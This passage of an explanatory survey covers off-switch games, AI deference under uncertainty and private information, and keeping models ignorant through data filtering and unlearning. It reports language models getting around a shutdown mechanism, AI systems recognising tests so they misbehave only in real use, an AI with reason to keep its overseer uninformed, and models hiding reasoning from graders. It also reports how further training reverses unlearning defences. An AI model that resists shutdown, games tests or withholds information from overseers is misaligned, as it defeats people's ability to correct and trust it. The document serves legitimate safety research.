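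For an AI that is uncertain, they work out how much human error it should accept. Suppose its belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the person allows an action worth $U$ with probability $\pi(U)$. Then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that she overrules the AI's best guess. The derivative $\pi'(U)$ measures how much more likely she is to allow an action when it is slightly better for her. The first term is therefore large when the AI is very uncertain and her decisions follow her interests closely. The second is what the AI would expect to lose if she overruled it just as often but at random. It should wait if the first term is larger.

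Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. Making it more uncertain gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### Agents that don't want the answer

Neth argues that an AI may not defer if it doesn't always value learning. It might handle uncertainty like Jonas, give extra weight to bad outcomes, or doubt that it will update correctly. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so real systems can at best approximate it, and a sophisticated AI would probably know this about itself.

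This objection is weak if Alice is always right and Rob has to do what she says. Whatever the hotel is worth to her, she then gets the higher of that amount and 0. Deferring is at least as good as booking in every case, so Rob needn't value learning or trust its own reasoning to prefer deferring. The objection matters more if Rob can reconsider after hearing her answer, because it might then refuse to listen for fear of using the answer badly.

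### Answers that may be wrong

Neth's other objection applies even to an AI that meets all the conditions of Good's theorem. Alice might say no when she would like the hotel, or yes when she wouldn't. She could be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. Suppose her answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, whether or not she would like the hotel. If Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, asking is worth

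$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 - 0.1\varepsilon\times 5 = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon.$$

Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob should book without asking if the error rate is above about 1.2%.

| What Rob thinks the booking is worth | Book without asking | Ask, if answers are always right | Error rate above which Rob won't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
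| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

Good's theorem still holds here. Its proof assumes that an agent keeps all its options after learning, but an agent that defers gives up the option of overruling the answer. Suppose the error rate is 2% and Alice says no. There is still about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. On average she would gain 45 if she liked it and lose 5 if she didn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8. If Rob could hear her answer and then choose freely, it would book whatever she said and expect 40, the same as if it hadn't asked. If Rob has to obey her answer, it expects slightly less than 40.

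Neth accepts that Rob is right to overrule an unreliable answer if Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But designers wanted a deferential AI because they didn't trust themselves to specify human preferences correctly. If answers can be wrong, whether the AI defers depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, and those beliefs may be just as hard to specify as the preferences themselves.

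Neth borrows a more serious case from Russell, in which an AI could stop climate change, but doing so would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident that people would approve, and thinks they might answer wrongly, it may go ahead without asking. This is less likely than the hotel figures suggest if the AI recognises the danger. Let $g$ be what it expects people to gain from an action in the cases where they would like it, and $l$ what it expects them to lose in the cases where they wouldn't, each weighted by its probability. If acting looks better than doing nothing, the AI should ask first as long as the error rate is below $l/(g+l)$. The 1.2% threshold is so low because Rob expects almost no harm from a bad booking. An AI that recognised even a small chance of a very large loss would still ask people who often gave wrong answers. The AI is therefore likely to turn the sky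 orange without asking mainly if it underestimates how much people would mind.

Neth thinks this leaves designers with a dilemma. They can prove that an AI will defer if they make strong assumptions, but real systems may not satisfy those assumptions. If they weaken the assumptions to cover more systems, they can prove little.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the AI knows, but a powerful AI may know a lot that people don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side have private information in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They look for the best joint policy, the pair of plans that gives the human and the AI the highest expected payoff.

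If the human knows everything the AI knows, there is an optimal joint policy in which the AI always waits. If the AI knows everything the human knows, including her preferences, there is an optimal joint policy in which it never waits. Between these extremes, the AI may do best by waiting in some situations and acting alone in others.

In the main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI has code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Running the code gives them both the following payoffs, and not running it gives them both 0.

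| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the person must decide without knowing what kind of code it has. She stops the code on version 1.0, where it would lose 1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where it would gain 2 on average. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1.

In the best joint policy, the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits if the code is modern. She again stops modern code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4. The AI can safely run legacy code because it does little harm on the wrong system, but modern code on version 1.0 crashes her computer.

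If the AI didn't know what kind of code it had, it would always wait and they would get 1. Its knowledge is worth 3/4 to them both, even if the person doesn't suspect the AI has it, because she would make the same choices. They would do better still if the AI could tell her which kind of code it had. Then it could always wait, and she would allow the code only when it worked, for an expected payoff of 2. They would also get 2 if she told the AI her version, but then it wouldn't need to wait.

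Limited communication can have the opposite effect. Garber and colleagues describe an AI that always waits if it can't send messages, but may act alone in most cases once it can choose between two messages. With their numbers, always waiting is equally good when the AI has two messages, so the example doesn't quite prove their claim. Reducing two of the losses by a quarter makes acting alone better.

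### How better information can reduce deference

The AI may wait less often when the human knows more, as a variant of the file deletion example shows. In this variant, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely kinds of code, A and B.

| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

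Suppose the person can see only the first digit of the version number. The best joint policy is then for the AI always to wait and for the person to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it otherwise. This gives an expected payoff of 1.

If she can see the full version number, she can allow the code on version 1.1 as well and stop it only on version 1.0. This works well for code B, because it prevents only the crash that loses 5. But it works badly for code A, because she stops it where it would gain 1 and allows it where it loses 2. The AI therefore runs code A without asking and waits only if it has code B. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. If a designer insisted that the AI still always wait, the expected payoff would be 7/6, which is 1/6 less.

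Giving the AI less information can also make it wait less. In another example, an AI that fixes software bugs knows whether a program has few, some or many. The programmer is either a novice, who always benefits from its help, or an expert, who benefits only if there are many bugs. The AI fixes the bugs immediately if there are many, and otherwise waits so that an expert can stop it. The expected payoff is 11/6. If the AI can't tell "some" from "many", it fixes the bugs immediately in both cases, because if it waited, experts would refuse its help even when there were many bugs. It then waits only if there are few bugs, and the expected payoff falls to 5/3.

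Part of the explanation is that the human can learn from the AI's decision to wait. Garber and colleagues give an example in which the human and the AI each see a number that is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Acting gains 2 if the numbers are different and loses 1 if they are the same. If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about its number, so she allows the action every time, for an expected payoff of 1/2. If the AI acts on its own when it sees a 1 and waits when it sees a 2, she knows that waiting means it saw a 2. She can then stop it if she also saw a 2, which raises the expected payoff to 3/4. What either side knows affects what the AI can most usefully signal by waiting, and so affects when it should wait.

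Garber and colleagues get the same surprising results when the human ignores what waiting reveals, so this is only part of the explanation. In the examples with three versions and with software bugs, she would make the same decisions whether or not she ignored this information. The AI also divides cases into those it can judge better and those she can judge better. New information for either of them can change where that division should be.

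More information can't make the best joint policy worse, but it can lower the expected payoff if the human ignores what waiting reveals. Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of computer and two equally likely programs, and the AI knows which program it has.

| Computer | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Kind 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kind 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Kind 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the person can tell only whether her computer is of kind 3, she allows a program on the other two kinds, where it gains 1/4 on average. The AI waits if it has program A and switches itself off if it has program B, so the expected payoff is 1/2. If she can tell all three kinds apart, she sees that a program loses 1/2 on average on kind 2, so she stops it there. She overlooks that the AI was waiting only with program A, which is safe on kind 2, and the expected payoff falls to 1/3.

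| What the person knows | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Only whether the computer is of kind 3 | 1/2 |
| The exact kind, but she ignores what waiting reveals | 1/3 |
| The exact kind, and she understands what waiting reveals | 1/2 |

Like Neth's bettor, she is worse off knowing a true fact because she doesn't use it correctly. An AI trying to help her would have a reason to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues compare this with earlier examples in which AI assistants interfere with what humans can observe.

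### What the models assume

In both games, the human and the AI share the same payoff and know the structure of the game. They make only one decision, and asking doesn't lower the payoff. When the AI is confident, even a small penalty for asking would matter. In the second hotel example, Rob would book without asking if asking Alice lowered the payoff by more than 0.5, even if her answers were always right. Garber and colleagues also mostly assume that the human is rational, and they admit that they don't know how often their examples resemble real situations.

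The best joint policy gives the human the highest payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that a policy under which the AI doesn't wait can still be worrying, because the payoff may not include everything people care about. It might account for the deleted files, for example, but not for how much the person values being asked.

The best joint policy can also be hard to find. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large examples. Researchers have made some practical progress with other assistance games. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that helps a Minecraft player in an environment with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

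Several later papers allow for human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any kind of irrationality, and finds that the AI's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the AI learns a person's preferences from a message she sends. The AI never disables the switch if she is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds a similar balance when other agents are involved. The more irrational the AI thinks the human is, the more uncertain it has to be before it will ask her.

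Some of people's apparent errors come from how they are asked to choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that a person who can't compare two options may choose differently each time she has to pick one. An AI that assumes she can always compare them will think her less rational than she is, and so have less reason to defer to her. Letting her answer "I can't compare these" would avoid this.

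An AI can also be hard to correct because it misses the purpose of what a person does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a robot helping someone build one of two shapes from blocks. The first shape requires the next block to go at the side, while for the second it can go at the side or on top. Suppose the person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes she is building as if alone thinks this move is certain for the first shape and 50% likely for the second. If its initial probability for the first shape is $b$, the move raises it to

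$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

This is less than one half if $b$ is below one third. A robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will therefore finish that shape whatever she does. If the robot instead expects her to choose moves that show what she wants, it can identify the right shape immediately. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove this for a class of games in which each goal can have its own distinguishing action.

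Other researchers want AI systems to accept shutdown without needing to be uncertain about human preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the game with private information and argues that a small set of utilities is enough to make an AI accept correction. Benavoli and colleagues propose that an instruction to shut down should take absolute priority over the AI's other tasks. They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence, than when it was in the user's message. The experiment shows that putting an instruction in a privileged place doesn't give it priority in practice, but it doesn't test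 whether models uncertain about human preferences would behave better.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers a person who asks an AI to shut down before it can interfere with the button. The request changes what the AI believes will happen if it stays on. An AI that cares about human preferences will probably also care whether it disobeys her, but this doesn't help with an AI that cares little about them.

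An AI that gave shutdown absolute priority would obey a person's order to stop even if it was sure she was wrong, so learning more about her would not weaken its reason to stop. But it would also obey when she was in fact mistaken. A self-driving car, for example, would have to stop if a toddler told it to.

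## Keeping AI systems uninformed by design

Rob, the assistant in the hotel example, was safer when it was unsure what Alice wanted, because it then had a reason to ask her. Designers can also leave a system ignorant of facts it would need to do harm, such as how to grow a dangerous virus, which mistakes people overlook, or when someone is testing it. This kind of ignorance makes some harmful plans harder to carry out, but it doesn't give the system a reason to behave well, and it lasts only until the system learns the facts elsewhere.

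### Chosen and imposed ignorance

A system's ignorance is chosen if it would turn down the facts when offered them, and imposed if others keep the facts from it and it would learn them if it could. A system has no reason to undermine ignorance it would choose. Designers who impose ignorance are working against the system's incentives, and they have to maintain the barrier as the system gets better at finding things out.

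*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI would have reason to choose ignorance. When the example is applied to hacking, a company's defences are equally likely to be strong or weak. An AI that wants to protect the company can publish proof of how strong they are, and a hacker then decides whether to attack.

| Hacker's choice | If the defences are strong | If the defences are weak |
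|---|---|---|
| Major attack | Company 0, hacker −2 | Company −10, hacker 3 |
| Minor attack | Company 2, hacker 1 | Company 2, hacker 2 |
| No attack | Company 3, hacker 2 | Company 3, hacker 0 |

If neither the AI nor the hacker knows how strong the defences are, the hacker does best with a minor attack, and the company gets 2. If the AI has inspected the defences and the hacker knows this, the AI publishes proof when they are strong, and the hacker stays away. The hacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The company's expected payoff is (3 − 10)/2, or −3.5. A promise never to publish anything wouldn't help, because the AI would have an incentive to break it whenever the defences were strong. If the AI had inspected them in secret, the hacker wouldn't take its silence as a sign of weakness, and the company's expected payoff would be 2.5.

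The AI therefore has a reason not to inspect the defences, as long as the hacker can see that it hasn't. In most cases where designers want a system to stay ignorant, the system has no such reason. A system designing a vaccine has a use for virology and would look it up if it could. A language model that only answers questions may have no use for virology, but some of its users do, and they may be able to teach it. Designers then have to try to stop them.

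### Filtering the training data

A language model learns facts from its training text, so the most direct way to keep it ignorant of a subject is to leave that subject out of that text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried this with biological knowledge related to dangerous pathogens, using fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for the dangerous ones.

The filter has two stages. First, a simple program searches each document for technical terms that a language model picked out from 24,453 papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms, and the filter keeps them all. A small language model then reads the rest and estimates how likely each is to contain unwanted knowledge. This stage can keep a page that tells readers to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens and remove one that explains how to make a pathogen. The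 filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the main model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words, with the last 50 billion drawn from a selection of higher-quality text. A "strong" filter used only the first stage, removing every document with at least two listed terms. This removed about 8% of the main text and 9% of the final selection. A "weak" filter treated the main text the same way but used both stages on the final selection, removing about 5% of it.

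On a four-choice test of the unwanted knowledge, the model trained on unfiltered text got about half the answers right. The filtered models scored close to chance, most clearly when they had to complete a sentence without seeing the four options. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests unrelated to biology. *Deep Ignorance*, an account of the same work by EleutherAI, the research organization that led it, adds that the strong filter slightly lowered scores on a broad test of general knowledge.

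Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. They trained the models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of scientific papers on the subject. The models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. For comparison, the researchers tested circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal activity when it begins to process an unwanted subject. A small amount of the same training undid circuit breaking. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles also undid it, but taught the filtered models nothing about the subject.

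The filtered models could still use the facts when someone supplied them. In another test, the models answered 1,000 questions about summaries of scientific papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models did little better than chance, but they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this improvement, though no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained a model on the subject and gave it the summary.

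O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps isn't much of an obstacle, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding suitable text, because the papers and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to assemble. EleutherAI doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, and hopes only that it will stop people who have little such data. The models were also small by current standards and answered only multiple-choice questions, so it is still unknown how much a filtered model would hinder someone trying to make a weapon.

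Filtering had a smaller effect in an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, where it lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's margin above chance.

A filter can also remove single tokens and leave the rest of the document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the rest of biology. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computation only about 30-fold. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

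### Removing knowledge after training

Machine unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a trained model, which saves the cost of training a new one. Schelling's prisoner could not forget her kidnapper's face once she had seen it, and knowledge seems similarly hard to remove from language models.

One well-known method, RMU, retrains a model so that its internal response to text on the unwanted subject becomes random. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that such a model relearned the subject well enough to match an unfiltered model within 50 steps of further training, on 13 million tokens about the subject. A strictly filtered model took about seven times as long to catch up, at 350 steps and 92 million tokens.

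Rathi and Radford found an even larger difference. Their biggest model needed only a thirteenth as much medical text to recover after RMU as it did after training with the medical tokens removed. But with both methods, the training needed for relearning shrank relative to the original training as models grew, and it shrank faster for RMU.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that further training easily reverses most unlearning because most methods mainly change the dominant components of a model's internal representations. Their method changes the minor components instead, and it resisted relearning substantially better in tests on three datasets, though it may still only delay the return of the knowledge. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), researchers have not settled whether existing methods remove knowledge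 or only stop a model from expressing it under certain conditions.

If a method only suppresses knowledge, a model that fails every question on a subject may still contain the answers. Filtering the training data gives developers better evidence that a model is ignorant, because they can check what text it was trained on, though they may have missed some of it.

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence that filtering can prevent misuse of open-weight models more robustly than other methods. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which has advisers from 30 countries. The update reports that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. But it warns that developers can't be sure of finding every harmful passage in such large collections of text, and it describes safeguards for open-weight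 models as immature overall. Stephen Casper, who co-led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, was one of the update's writers, so its endorsement of filtering is not wholly independent.

According to the update, filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request.

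### Withholding knowledge about people

Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, call for more research on advanced AI systems that don't model human psychology or preferences. Their main reason is that people can check such a system's work more reliably. They imagine a system that designs public transport for a new city. If the system knows nothing about what people tend to approve of, a design that looks good to a human reviewer probably is good, but otherwise the design may look good only because the system has learned what reviewers like.

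Suppose half the system's designs are good. The reviewer approves every good design and misses the flaws in 10% of the bad ones. Building a good design is worth 100 to the city, building a bad one is worth −300, and building nothing is worth 0. A system that knows which flaws she misses can put only those flaws in its bad designs.

| What the system knows | Share of designs built | City's expected payoff |
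|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the reviewer's blind spots | 55% | 35 |
| Her blind spots, and she knows it | 0% | 0 |
| Her blind spots, in secret | 100% | −100 |

A reviewer who knows that the system can fool her learns nothing from inspecting its designs, so she rejects them all. A system that only wanted its designs built would choose not to learn her blind spots if she were certain to find out what it knew. But it would learn them if the chance of discovery were below 45%. Whether the system chooses ignorance or people have to impose it therefore depends on how well they can inspect the system.

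Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a system with a good model of human psychology could more easily manipulate people or hide what it was doing. A programming error that made a system pursue the opposite of its intended goal would probably do more harm if that goal concerned what people want than if it concerned solving puzzles. They also point out that others can influence a system that cares about human values by threatening those values.

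Kumar and Garrabrant admit that such systems may be hard to build and use. People would have to specify each task precisely, in terms that don't depend on human preferences, and such specifications usually leave out something they care about. The assistance games in the previous section take the opposite approach, since an AI can't defer to Alice sensibly without some model of what her answers mean. Most tasks also contain information about people. A transport system has to suit its passengers, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever designed them. They suggest training a system in a computer-generated world instead of on human text and video, but this would give up the source of almost everything current language models learn.

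### Withholding knowledge of the system's own situation

An AI system whose goals conflict with its developers' could behave well during tests and pursue its own goals afterwards. To do this reliably, it has to know that it is an AI, that its developers will correct or switch off one that misbehaves, and how to recognise a test. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes withholding this knowledge by filtering out text about how AI systems work and how researchers detect dangerous ones.

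Suppose one in ten of an AI system's tasks is a test. The system gains 1 each time it misbehaves in real use and loses 20 each time it misbehaves in a test. If it can't tell which tasks are tests, misbehaving gives it an average of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 per task, so it behaves well and gets 0. If it can secretly recognise tests, it misbehaves only in real use and gets an average of 0.9 per task. If its developers know that it can recognise tests, they have no reason to trust its test results and may never put it to use, in which case it again gets 0.

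This system would therefore find out what it hasn't been told if it could do so in secret. A system that shared its developers' goals might choose to stay ignorant, because tests it couldn't recognise would reveal its faults better, so the measure is resisted most by the systems it is meant to control.

The 2023 proposal starts with a crude version, in which developers leave machine-learning papers and the main online forums about AI safety out of the training data. The proposal's guess is that this would remove about 80% of the relevant text. One objection is that researchers want AI systems to help with safety research. The proposal's answer is that developers could train a system on filtered text, check that it is safe, and only then teach it about the field, while still withholding the details of their tests. Another objection is that a very capable system could work out what was missing.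 The proposal allows for this possibility but still recommends trying filtering, on the grounds that its downsides are small.

Later evidence makes this objection look stronger. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) treats logical reasoning as a route to situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. It distinguishes five levels, from recognising that one is an AI to predicting one's own behaviour. It describes current models as reliable at the lowest level and finds early signs of the second, which is the ability to tell a test from real use. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that a model's awareness of being tested rose during a training run. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that research into whether developers can prevent situational awareness is still at an early stage.

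Developers who want a well-behaved system may also do better to add text about AI than to filter it out. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that removing discussion of AI from the training text made models misbehave less, but adding invented stories about well-behaved AI systems, at about 1% of the text, worked far better. On one set of questions, adding these stories reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Adding stories about badly behaved systems raised the rate to 51%.

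Developers can also choose ignorance for themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice was to keep a model's reasoning hidden from the automated graders it uses in training. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to hide that reasoning without giving up the behaviour behind it. The developer therefore gains by not reacting to everything it could see, like an employer who stays at arm's length. Other monitors can still read the reasoning, as long as what they find doesn't affect the model's training.

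### What the ignorance costs

The most obvious drawback is that the model becomes less useful. Few subjects are purely dangerous, and a model that knows no medicine can't help a doctor. Filtering can also weaken a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford's filtered models did slightly worse at biology, though not at other sciences, and stricter filters lowered performance in all areas. Bengio and colleagues note that such losses can conflict with developers' commercial aims. For example, programming skill is very valuable but also helps with cyberattacks.

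Developers can reduce this drawback by giving the knowledge only to people they trust. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and giving selected users a version later trained on the missing material. EleutherAI suggests connecting the model to a database of sensitive facts only for trusted users. The model's ability to use facts it has never learned would then be an advantage. Both approaches work only if the developer controls access to the model, so they don't help with models that anyone can download.

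A system that doesn't know who is asking may be unable to help one side without helping the other. Mattsson and colleagues describe a treasure hidden in one of two places. A defender and an attacker each choose one place to search. If only one of them chooses correctly, that one keeps the whole treasure, and otherwise they split it equally. Without advice, each expects half. If an AI tells only the defender where to look, her expected share rises to three quarters. If the attacker gets the answer too, her share falls back to half. Withholding facts about users may protect their privacy, but it can also force a system to choose between refusing honest people and assisting dangerous ones.

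Ignorance also leads to mistakes. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, some answers were nonsense, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Others were coherent but false. A person who relied on such an answer might be worse off than if the model had refused to reply. The researchers were able to train models to refuse, and a model trained with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing many other questions. But filtered models were poor at telling one part of medicine from another, so it would be hard for a developer to permit questions about neurology while blocking those about infectious diseases.

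Filtering may fail if a system can use the remaining data to work out what was removed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents. They think sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. In their experiments, filtering became more effective as models got larger, but this trend could reverse in models much larger than theirs.

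Search tools are a more immediate problem. In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, someone had to put the missing facts in the prompt, but an agent with internet access could find them itself, and would have a reason to look if they helped with its task. To keep it ignorant, a developer would have to control its searches as well as its training data, which would make it less useful for research. Rathi and Radford think filtering would still help, because a model that learns a subject during a task must reason about it at length, which gives a monitor more chances to notice.
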